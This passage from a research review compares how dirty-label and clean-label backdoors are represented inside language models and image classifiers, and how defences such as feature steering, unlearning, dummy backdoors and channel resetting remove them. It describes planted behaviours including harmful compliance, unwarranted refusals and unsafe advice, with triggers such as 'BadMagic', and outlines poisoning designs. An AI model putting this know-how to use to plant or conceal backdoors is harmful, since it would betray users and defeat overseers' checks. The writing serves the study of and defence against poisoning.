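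Testing each type alone would not be enough, because components can compensate for each other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of replacing a group of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus the interactions among them. In GPT-2 small, a language model whose circuit for one grammatical task is well known, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced the preference for the right answer less than replacing those of only the 26 heads in the circuit. Some heads appear unimportant until others stop working, and then take over their role. Researchers should therefore clamp each type alone, and then everything except that type.

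Another missing control is to choose features in a dirty-label model and clamp the same features in a clean-label model with the same trigger and task, then do the reverse. Zeng and colleagues choose a new set of features for each backdoored model, and Karayalçin and colleagues find a new direction for each vision transformer. Mahmoud and colleagues do reuse features across backdoors, by steering.

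Researchers could also run the test in reverse, by setting the suspicious features in a clean model to their values in the poisoned model. If those features carry the backdoor, the clean model should start to give the attacker's label. However, features whose removal stops a behaviour may not produce it when added. In one of Antoun and colleagues' runs, removing a few features cut the share of German output from 92% to zero, but none of the features they tested produced German when added to ordinary prompts.

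Even with these controls, clamping would not show how the model normally computes the backdoored answer. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a successful intervention can bypass the natural computation. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes that replacing activations can create states the model would not reach by itself or open pathways that are normally dormant. Both problems could arise here because a clamped vector mixes features from two models. In *Weight Patching* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues add that an activation can matter because it collects signals from earlier layers, even if the relevant training changes are elsewhere. They replace selected weights instead, which could help to find where each kind of poison altered a backdoored model.

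## Whether separately trained backdoors share features and circuits

Researchers choose the features to clamp separately for each model, so clamping can't show whether two backdoors rely on the same ones. To test this, they can take features, directions or weights identified with one backdoor and try them on another. Several studies did this in 2026 and found that backdoors with different triggers and behaviours have a lot in common, whereas Zeng and colleagues concluded that models encode dirty-label and clean-label backdoors differently. These findings conflict only if the backdoors found to be similar include both dirty-label and clean-label ones.

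### Five features in Qwen3-8B

Mahmoud and colleagues planted seven backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and looked for shared features among three of them. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a warning that it was watching the user, and one locked the model until the user gave a password. For each backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the original, then ranked sparse autoencoder features by the average difference in activation (PT minus CT, in terms of the four conditions). Five features reached the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

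Chance can't explain this overlap, because the autoencoder has about 65,000 features and three random lists of ten would almost never overlap. Ordinary fine-tuning might explain some of it, because the backdoored models were compared with the original model rather than one fine-tuned on clean data. The warning and password backdoors also shared a training dataset and were measured on maths questions from the same source.

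To test whether the features have any effect, Mahmoud and colleagues steered the models. They added a multiple of a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual vector $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature, which should stop the backdoor on triggered prompts. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies it, which might produce the attacker's behaviour without the trigger. The table shows the percentage by which suppressing each feature reduced the ASR. The last four backdoors were not used to choose the features.

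| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Fixed warning | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, weight-edited | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

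The password lock's trigger restores normal behaviour, which makes its zeros less surprising. In the other rows, the features are more specialised than "shared" suggests. F33881 nearly eliminates the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor but barely affects the fixed warning. F25828 completely stops the refusal backdoor but has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. No feature reduces the ASR of the weight-edited backdoor by more than 42%. The backdoors seem to use an overlapping set of features rather than a single common mechanism.

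Steering that damaged the model's output would also lower the ASR, because an incoherent answer is neither a refusal nor harmful advice. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the quality of the steered answers. The uneven results in the table are some evidence against general damage, which would probably have lowered the ASR in every row.

The results for amplification are weaker evidence. On the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, amplifying any one of the five features produced the attacker's label on 65% to 91% of prompts without the trigger. But a direction unrelated to sentiment, which the researchers built from yes/no questions such as whether the model is trustworthy, produced that label every time. With only two labels, steering strongly in many different directions may flip the answer. The study has no control using random features, which would have shown how often this happens.

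### Detecting and preventing backdoors with shared features

In each of six models, Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts using ten features of the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

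These averages include the backdoor that the classifier was trained on. The average for Qwen3-8B leaves out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.52, little better than guessing. Including it lowers the average from 0.78 to 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two types of classifier scored 0.29 on the refusal backdoor, so it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

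Preventing backdoors worked better than detecting them. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the defender removes the shared features' directions from the model's activations while training it on the poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the ASR of the country backdoor from 89% to 2% and that of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed in the models with reported scores. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and in the smallest Gemma model the ASR of the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

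This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than steering is, because training could have built the backdoor along other directions and mostly did not. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not try removing five unrelated directions of similar importance, which might also have made the backdoors harder to learn.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared how different triggers change a model's activations. For each trigger, they averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without it, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers. All of their main backdoors were designed to make the model answer harmful requests.

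When both triggers had the same form, such as two inserted strings, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. When one trigger was an inserted string and the other was a literary style or sentence structure, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8. However, a single model learned both backdoors in each pair together, which may make the similarity higher than it would be between separate models.

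Their defence uses this similarity by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to give harmful answers when a request contains the word "BadMagic", while still refusing other harmful requests. The defender then fine-tunes the model again to refuse even when "BadMagic" is present. Each step uses 200 examples containing "BadMagic". Across three models and three unknown triggers, the ASR of the unknown backdoor fell from 55–93% to 0–7%.

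Plain safety training was much less effective. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals without the dummy backdoor left the three unknown backdoors with attack success rates of 24%, 58% and 88%. A useful further control would be to teach the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting the dummy backdoor. If this worked equally well, the defence might be teaching the model to ignore odd insertions, but that can't be the full explanation because the defence also removed backdoors triggered by a Shakespearean style and by a sentence structure.

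A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never chose. Before the researchers planted the dummy in Llama, a model whose backdoor used a long random string already gave harmful answers to 33% of requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of requests with no trigger. "BadMagic" had much less effect on models whose backdoors used a style or a sentence structure, which gave harmful answers to 9% and 5% of these requests, respectively. Some of the similarity between backdoors that use inserted strings may therefore come from a general response to unusual text.

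### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a wider range of behaviours by planting eight backdoors in each of four Llama and Qwen models. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two changed the text to upper or lower case. They then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time, using text that continued normally after the trigger.

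In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Unlearning the other kinds of backdoor did not remove the fixed-sentence backdoors. Training on the same sort of text without any triggers removed no backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each removal changes different parts of the model. For each attention head and feedforward layer $\ell$, they measured how far its activations on inputs with a given trigger moved when the model unlearned backdoor $b$. If $h_0^{(\ell)}$ and $h_b^{(\ell)}$ are the activations before and after unlearning, the average movement is

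$$\bar d_b^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\cos\left(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_b^{(\ell)}(x)\right)\right]$$

They then compared two removals by adding up the differences in movement:

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|$$

A low value means that unlearning $b'$ changed each part of the model about as much as unlearning $b$ did. These values closely tracked the remaining ASR, with rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models.

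The correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. The measure compares only the size of the movements, so two removals could push a layer in opposite directions and still get a perfect score. Some correlation is also expected without a shared mechanism, because once a model stops switching to French, for whatever reason, its later layers must behave more like those of a model that has unlearned the French trigger.

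Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore that pattern in general, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. To test this, they replaced the trigger of the positive backdoor with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the positive backdoor, while unlearning the owls noticeably weakened the French one. But the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers were also three rare words, and those backdoors survived, so learning to ignore the pattern can't explain all the results.

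### Weights that several backdoors change

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, looked for common ground in a model's weights. The defender makes several pairs of models from the suspect one, usually six. One model in each pair learns a new backdoor, while the other trains only on the clean data. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's leaves a difference $\Delta_i$ that should mostly reflect the poison. Each channel $j$, a unit in a feedforward layer, then gets a score:

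$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\left\{0,\ \cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\right\}$$

The first term is the average size of the change across the $N$ pairs. The second term is high when different backdoors change the channel in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, then briefly fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair it.

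Li and Kim tried this on two Llama 2 chat models with five attacks for each target behaviour. For backdoors that changed the sentiment of the output, the average ASR fell from 28% to 2% in the smaller model and from 52% to 3% in the larger. For backdoors that caused unwarranted refusals, it fell from 82% to 7% in the smaller model and from 85% to 26% in the larger. The choice of channels matters. In one refusal test where the defender could edit only a small add-on to the model, the ASR was 10.7% after the method was applied, but 90.7% when the researchers chose channels at random and then did the same fine-tuning.

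Li and Kim describe the high-scoring channels as a shared "backdoor signature", but agreement in direction contributes almost nothing to the result. In the same refusal test, scoring channels only by the size of the change left an ASR of 10.3%, while scoring them only by direction left 77.0%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that different backdoors strongly change many of the same channels, but it does not show that they change them in the same way.

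The defender's new backdoors can also closely resemble the attacker's. In Li and Kim's illustration, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces the reply "You are stupid!", and one of the defender's triggers, "PurpleWolf", produces "You are garbage!". Some of the channels these two backdoors share may simply help the model write insults.

A related defence, *Plato's Form* (2026), builds a "prototype" from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It finds the affected layers of a suspect model and suppresses only the components that align with the prototype. The paper reports that this method balances removing backdoors and preserving the model's abilities better than six other defences.

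### Ordinary circuits in the Gaperon models

The evidence so far shows that an intervention can carry over from one backdoor to another, but it reveals little about how any of the backdoors work. The most detailed accounts of how they work come from studies of Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. The triggers are the Latin phrases, one for French and one for German, that Antoun and colleagues studied with sparse autoencoders.

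In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers use the same attention heads that normally carry the output language. They gave the model a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They found the heads that normally carry the output language through a similar comparison between English and foreign-language contexts. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists, depending on the language and model size, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

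Disabling the shared heads harmed German text much more than disabling random heads did, both with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the causal evidence for the shared heads comes mainly from German. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French showed no significant effect because it is close to a default language for Gaperon.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces how the French trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where the feedforward part turns it into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

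Between these stages, the signal is hard to recognise as French. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English using the activations at each layer. The probes recognised real French text at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Corrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was still there. The study describes the signal as perpendicular to the model's normal French direction, but that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so it is safer to say only that the probes miss the signal.

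Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning either of the two language triggers in the 8-billion-parameter model also removed the other. This fits Antoun and colleagues' finding that the triggers share some detector features in that model.

### Isolated in one layer, entangled in another

The Gaperon results complicate the contrast between isolated dirty-label backdoors and entangled clean-label ones. The poison for the French trigger resembles dirty-label poison because it pairs English text with a continuation in the wrong language. The trigger looks isolated in the middle layers, where probes for ordinary French don't detect it, but entangled in the final layers, where the model uses the same mechanisms as for ordinary French.

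Counting feature types at a single layer captures only one stage of this process. Suppose dirty-label and clean-label backdoors go through the same stages, but clean-label ones join ordinary processing a few layers earlier. A comparison at one layer could then find mostly interaction features in dirty-label backdoors and mostly mixed features in clean-label ones, even though the two differ only in depth.

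Li and Kim found further evidence that dirty-label backdoors are not confined to a small part of the model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they undid the weight changes from poisoned training in one part of the model at a time. The backdoor survived when they undid all the changes to the attention layers, but not when they undid all the changes to the feedforward layers. It also survived when they undid the changes to up to 11 consecutive feedforward layers, or shuffled the changes between layers.

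They conclude that a change in any single layer can activate the backdoor. This doesn't fit their finding that undoing the changes in 12 layers is enough to stop it, since the other 20 of that model's 32 layers would still contain poisoned changes. The backdoor is spread over many layers, although those layers could all write to the same few features in the residual stream.

Existing defences also give very different results on different dirty-label backdoors. In Zeng and colleagues' cross-test, dirty-label backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 15.6% after CROW. When Iwahana and colleagues applied CROW to three dirty-label backdoors in the instruction-tuned version of that model, the ASR stayed between 76% and 91%, at most eight percentage points lower than before. In Li and Kim's tests, the average ASRs after CROW were 9% and 24% for sentiment backdoors, but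 51% and 68% for refusal backdoors.

Differences in settings may explain part of this variation. But CROW's results vary about as much among dirty-label backdoors as they do between dirty-label and clean-label ones, and the second difference is the one the structural explanation is supposed to account for. If CROW fails this often on dirty-label backdoors, its failure on clean-label ones may have little to do with the labels.

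### The backdoor or the behaviour?

Backdoors may share features because they make the model do similar things. Any backdoor that produces harmful answers has to get past the model's tendency to refuse, and any backdoor that produces French has to use whatever the model uses to write French. Features for these tasks would exist even without a backdoor.

Iwahana and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this. When they removed a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, an unknown backdoor for harmful compliance mostly survived. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and rose from 83% to 84% in Mistral. Removing a dummy with the same aim as the unknown backdoor had brought the ASR close to zero in all three models.

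Antoun and colleagues' experiments show that a feature can produce a backdoor's behaviour without being specific to the backdoor. When they trained some autoencoders on text that contained neither trigger, one of the resulting features switched ordinary English prompts to French 91% of the time, and another switched them to German 93% of the time. This is another reason to be cautious about Mahmoud and colleagues' amplification results, because a feature that produces the attacker's behaviour may be an ordinary feature for that behaviour.

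The shared features in Qwen3-8B also failed to stop a backdoor with a narrower effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. None of the five shared features reliably stopped this, but two features specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel did.

Other results suggest that similar behaviour only partly explains why backdoors have similar effects inside a model. Iwahana and colleagues compared two backdoor triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model answer harmful requests without any change to its weights. They chose 16 prompts on which all three produced nearly the same answer. The two triggers' effects on the model's activations were still more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's effect. The triggers' effects also remained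 highly similar on four prompts where their answers differed substantially.

This suggests that learned triggers share something beyond the answers they produce. But both triggers were inserted strings that the model learned in the same training run, and either fact could have made them more alike. Comparing a string trigger with a style trigger, each learned in a separate training run, would be more informative. Similarly, the transfer between French and letter case in Bouger and colleagues' models can't come from a shared output, but it could come from the triggers' shared form.

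If much of the sharing comes from the behaviour the backdoors produce, dirty-label and clean-label backdoors with the same target should share features. For example, two backdoors that make a classifier answer "positive" will both use features that favour "positive", especially in late layers. Even if both backdoors use those features, Zeng and colleagues could still be right that the trigger activates them by different routes.

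### Which kinds of poison the studies cover

None of these studies compares dirty-label with clean-label poison, and almost all of their attacks pair the trigger with an output the input would not normally get. In Mahmoud and colleagues' example of a sentiment backdoor, the model labels a review as negative even though it calls a phone "fast and incredible". Iwahana and colleagues pair triggered harmful requests with harmful answers, Bouger and colleagues replace the normal continuation of a text, and Li and Kim add the attacker's response to each poisoned example. In Gaperon, the text after the trigger continues in an unexpected language.

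There are two possible exceptions. *Plato's Form* reports success against "triggerless" attacks, and at least one published attack of that type uses clean labels. The backdoor for the year 2027 also loosely resembles a clean-label attack, because no single answer about Israeli food is wrong. But the year is the model's only cue for which answer to give, whereas in a typical clean-label attack the rest of the input already supports the label.

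The studies therefore show that backdoors with different triggers and behaviours can share features or circuits, but they do not show that dirty-label and clean-label backdoors do. They still make it more plausible that one defence could work against both. If removing a backdoor triggered by an inserted string can also disable one triggered by Shakespearean style, the same transfer would fail between dirty-label and clean-label backdoors only if correct labels changed a backdoor more than a completely different trigger does.

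The weight-edited backdoor had the same target behaviour as the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, yet the shared features suppressed it much less and detected it hardly better than chance. How an attacker plants a backdoor can evidently affect what it shares with other backdoors. Clean-label and dirty-label poisoning plant backdoors in different ways, so the resulting backdoors may also differ inside the model.

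Iwahana and colleagues' defence would be a quick way to find out. A clean-label version of their attack would add the trigger only to harmless requests that the model already answers, and leave the answers unchanged. If this produced a working backdoor for harmful requests, the researchers could plant and remove a dirty-label dummy backdoor and see whether the clean-label one disappeared too. Planting and removing the dummy took less than nine minutes per model on a single graphics processor.

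## Comparisons that change one factor at a time

In most studies, the dirty-label and clean-label backdoors differ in more than their labels, often in their triggers, strength and number of poisoned examples. Any of these could change what happens inside a model. A few studies vary one factor and hold most of the others fixed, so they give a better idea of how much the labels matter.

### What changes along with the labels

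Attack strength is the most obvious confounder. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) compares attacks that each poison 0.1% of the training data. Ordinary clean-label poisoning of CIFAR-10 had an average attack success rate of 7% in one type of network, while a redesigned clean-label attack reached 82% and outperformed the dirty-label attacks. Clean-label attacks can therefore differ greatly in strength, so the result of a comparison with dirty-label attacks depends on which clean-label attack the researcher picks.

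An attacker can make up for a weak signal by poisoning more examples, but then the two backdoors also differ in how many examples were poisoned. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), 37 dirty-label examples were enough to plant a backdoor in TabNet, a network for data in tables. A clean-label attack on the same dataset needed 121 examples for a similar ASR. On two other datasets, clean-label attacks needed about twice as much poison as dirty-label ones.

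Researchers sometimes change the examples as well as the labels when they compare dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. In two of their four clean-label attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues altered the images to make them hard to classify before adding the trigger, but they did not do this for their dirty-label attacks.

Dirty-label and clean-label examples that teach the same backdoor must use different texts. Suppose a researcher takes a negative film review that contains the trigger and is labelled "positive", and corrects only the label. The example now pairs the trigger with "negative", which teaches the model the opposite of the backdoor. To get a clean-label attack, the researcher has to replace the review with a positive one and keep the "positive" label.

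Comparing dirty-label and clean-label backdoors means comparing how strongly the content of the examples supports their labels, which can vary by degree. A lukewarm positive review is correctly labelled, but it supports that label less than a glowing one does. Turner and colleagues found that their clean-label attack worked much better with images that were hard to classify.

Zeng and colleagues controlled more of these factors than most researchers have, using the same models, datasets and types of trigger for dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. But they do not report how many examples they poisoned, and their attack success rates are often too high to show differences in strength. On SST-2, for example, the rare-word backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in all three models with both dirty and clean labels.

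### Different triggers with the same kind of label

Karayalçin and colleagues studied only dirty-label attacks, so labelling can't explain the differences they found. Their models were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and keep a vector for each one. An extra vector, the summary token, collects information about the whole image, and the model uses it to predict the class.

Removing a single direction from each model's weights reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except one on CIFAR-100 that blends a fixed picture into the whole image. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

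The backdoors looked less alike when the researchers followed the trigger's signal through the layers. They added the backdoor direction to clean images at one layer at a time, either in every token or only in the summary token. For triggers with a fixed pattern, changing every token worked from the earliest layers, but changing only the summary token did not work until much later layers. For faint triggers spread over the image, such as a slight warping, the signal reached the summary token earlier.

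Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each patch contains enough of a faint, spread-out trigger for the model to detect it there. A fixed trigger looks different in each patch it covers, so the model needs detectors for particular positions and has to combine their results.

The amount of poison mattered less. For one of the faint triggers, the curves had similar shapes whether the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training data, and the signal appeared in the summary token at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. The other attacks were similarly consistent. At 1% poison the curves changed slightly, but those backdoors were also weaker, which could explain the change.

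These differences were enough to make a defence fail on some attacks but not others. Karayalçin and colleagues designed a check for early-layer weights that align unusually well with the output direction of one class. It easily caught two attacks with faint triggers, gave borderline results for a third and missed patch triggers completely. If the patch attacks had been the clean-label ones, the results would have looked like an effect of labelling.

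Zeng and colleagues avoid this mistake because they use the same triggers for both paradigms. The vision results still give a useful baseline, because a difference between dirty-label and clean-label backdoors means more if it exceeds the difference between two dirty-label backdoors with different triggers. The difference in Zeng and colleagues' feature counts exceeds that baseline, but the counts have other problems, including changing with the thresholds in impossible ways.

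### The same trigger with different labels

Xu and colleagues come closest to changing only the labelling. They designed a clean-label attack on image classifiers and ran a dirty-label version with the same trigger, target class and training settings. Then they applied two defences. CLP removes the parts of a network most likely to amplify small changes in the input, and FT-SAM fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights. The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as percentages.

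| Share of training data poisoned | Labels | ASR, no defence | ASR after CLP | ASR after FT-SAM | Clean accuracy, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | clean | 98.0 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 93.4 |
| 5% | dirty | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 91.6 |
| 1% | clean | 93.5 | 87.6 | 79.2 | 94.3 |
| 1% | dirty | 100 | 40.8 | 47.0 | 93.6 |
| 0.5% | clean | 92.9 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 94.4 |
| 0.5% | dirty | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 94.4 |

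Xu and colleagues conclude that the dirty-label version was less robust, although it had a higher ASR before any defence. Averaged over the three poisoning rates, it kept an ASR of 79% after CLP and 49% after FT-SAM, compared with 87% and 79% for the clean-label version. But the dirty-label backdoor survived better in three of the six comparisons, including both at the lowest poisoning rate.

FT-SAM's results are the hardest to reconcile with a general claim about labels. At 5% poison, it removed the dirty-label backdoor and left most of the clean-label one, much as BEEAR and CROW did in Zeng and colleagues' tests. At 0.5%, it had no real effect on the dirty-label backdoor and weakened the clean-label one. Testing only one of these rates would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other, so the missing poisoning rates in Zeng and colleagues' cross-test are a more serious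 omission than they might seem.

Xu and colleagues conjecture that wrong labels weaken the connection between the ordinary content of images and their true classes, because the mislabelled images come from many classes. A clean-label attack changes images in only one class and leaves that connection intact. Clean accuracy offers some support for this conjecture. It was 1.8 points lower with wrong labels at 5% poison, but no different at 0.5%. The dirty-label backdoor also stopped being easier to remove at 0.5%. The conjecture doesn't explain why the dirty-label backdoor survived CLP perfectly at 5%. Xu and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

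Their attacker also controls training and uses that control to make the backdoor harder to remove, so the results may not apply to an attacker who can only poison the data.

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a visible trigger, a small picture of a car pasted onto 5% of the training images. CLP left the attack success rate at 100% for the dirty-label backdoors and lowered it by at most four points for the clean-label ones. FT-SAM reduced it to between 7% and 31% for all the backdoors. Neither defence separated the two types as we would expect from the cross-test.

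Before any defence was applied, the clean-label attack had an ASR of 94% when the target class was "aeroplane" but 75% when it was "car". The dirty-label attack reached 100% for both. This makes sense if the model learns a trigger only as far as it helps with classification, since a small extra car adds little information to a picture that already shows one. The effect of labelling can therefore depend on the trigger, and an experiment with a single trigger could miss this.

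### The same detector with different features

When a detector misses a backdoor, it may be bad at recognising poison, or it may be using features in which the poison no longer stands out. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. It studies an attack that mislabels 3% of CIFAR-10's training images and leaves the images themselves unchanged, yet the trained model still responds to a trigger at test time. The examples are mislabelled as in a standard dirty-label attack, but no training image contains the trigger.

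One of their detectors compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. If $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images whose features are most similar to those of image $i$, and $\tilde y$ is the label in the training data, the score is the share of neighbours that disagree:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde y_j \neq \tilde y_i\right]$$

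A dog labelled "cat" should score high if its neighbours are mostly correctly labelled dogs. Dey and Islam computed this score with features from three sources and used the AUROC to measure how well it ranked mislabelled images above correctly labelled ones. The results below are for an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model | 0.546 |
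| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of network as the poisoned model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned model's result is close to guessing, but the same detector works very well with DINOv2's features, so the detector is not the cause. The last row shows that a classifier trained on labels can still learn features suited to finding mistakes in them, because the same architecture gives the best result of all when its training labels are correct. The poor result must therefore come from training on the poisoned labels, which presumably moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats, where their neighbours have the same label.

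The conclusion held for three other detectors that compare an image with its label. All four did badly with the poisoned model's features and far better with the other two sources, on this pair of classes and on another. The conclusion did not hold for activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without considering whether the labels fit. Its AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 with the poisoned model's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's.

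A score so far below 0.5 suggests that the clustering separated many of the mislabelled images but marked the wrong group as suspicious. The two groups were almost equal in size, which gave little basis for the usual rule of suspecting the smaller one. Whether a set of features is useful for finding mislabelled images therefore depends on the test.

Dey and Islam also show that an unfair setting can easily make a good detector look bad. When they used the SPECTRE filter to remove the 2,728 images with the highest scores in the whole dataset, it found 23% of the poison, compared with 81% when they removed the same number from the target class alone. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, so most of the images removed in the first test came from the wrong classes.

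The study covers one dataset, one type of network and one trigger that worked. DINOv2 also has an advantage on CIFAR-10 because its training data included similar images. Its features might be much less useful for medical scans.

Clean-label poison would probably give a different pattern, because the neighbour check looks for a mismatch between image and label, and correctly labelled poison has none. The check should therefore fail with features from any source, and the cause would be the detector itself. The same detector could fail on both kinds of poison for different reasons, which a table of success rates would not show.

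The same approach could help explain the failures in language models. Researchers who know the trigger could skip BEEAR's search for a vector that imitates it and instead supply the average change that the trigger causes in a clean-label model. If the repair then worked, the search caused the earlier failure. If the repair still failed but worked on a dirty-label model with the same settings, the clean-label trigger probably doesn't act through one consistent shift, which would support the structural explanation.

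### Correct and wrong labels in one attack

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* combines both kinds of label in one attack. In a standard dirty-label attack on a single source class, the trigger often also causes errors on images from other classes. To reduce these errors, the attack adds the trigger to some images from those other classes and keeps their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger unless the image comes from the source class.

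The dirty-label poison stayed at 0.1% of the training data, and only the amount of correctly labelled poison varied. Each detection figure below comes from five detector runs on each of ten backdoored models. A run counts as a success only if it also identifies the target class.

| Correctly labelled poison, % of training data | ASR (%) | Triggered images from other classes sent to the target (%) | Backdoors detected (%) |
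|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2 | 54.3 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 93.6 | 29.3 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 92.1 | 24.6 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 87.1 | 12.5 | 62 |
| 0.30 | 88.9 | 11.8 | 46 |

The detector searches for a class whose logit margin it can raise unusually high with an artificial input, while keeping that input away from the class's normal features. It relies on the trigger's features being separate from those normal features. With 0.10% correctly labelled poison, detection fell from 96% to 70%, although the attack success rate barely changed.

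The total amount of poison also rose, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, since more poison usually makes a backdoor easier to detect. In another test, the researchers raised the poisoning rate of four attacks to 10%, from starting rates of 1% to 5%, and the same detector's success rose for all four, in one case from 36% to 88%. The effect was not limited to one detector, since adding correctly labelled poison lowered detection in 36 of the 40 combinations of ten detectors and four triggers tested on CIFAR-10, while the ASR changed by no more than about four points.

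This is good evidence that correctly labelled examples can change how a backdoor looks from the outside. It is weaker evidence about clean-label attacks, where correctly labelled examples tie the trigger to the target class. The extra examples here limit where the trigger works, and they come from classes that are neither source nor target.

A better explanation is that the model now has to combine the trigger with the content of the image. Zhang and colleagues found something similar. When they trained a trigger to work only on images from one class, the backdoor's gradients overlapped more with those of normal classification. Both results suggest that a dirty-label backdoor can become entangled with normal features if the training data require it.

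The same study includes a rough measure of entanglement for eight attacks, one of which is Turner and colleagues' ordinary clean-label attack. The researchers compared triggered images with clean images of the target class, using the features the model normally relies on to recognise that class. In the deepest layer tested, the similarity was 0.22 for the clean-label attack and between 0.21 and 0.63 for the seven dirty-label attacks, so the clean-label backdoor was among the least entangled.

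This result conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' account, in which clean-label backdoors are the entangled ones. But it comes from a single attack, whose altered training images force the model to rely on the trigger more than ordinary clean-label poison would. The result may be due more to the difficulty of the images than to their labels.

### The missing experiment

No published study has compared the internal features of dirty-label and clean-label backdoors after matching their triggers, amounts of poison and strength. The tools to do this exist, and the film-review classifier would be a reasonable place to start.

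Researchers would add poisoned reviews to the same clean training set for every model, without removing any of the clean reviews. Every poisoned review would contain the trigger and have the label "positive". The poisoned reviews would differ in how well their text supports that label, as measured by a clean model: some would be clearly negative, some positive but lukewarm, and some clearly positive. Researchers would include the lukewarm reviews to separate the effect of a correct label from the effect of text that is easy to classify.

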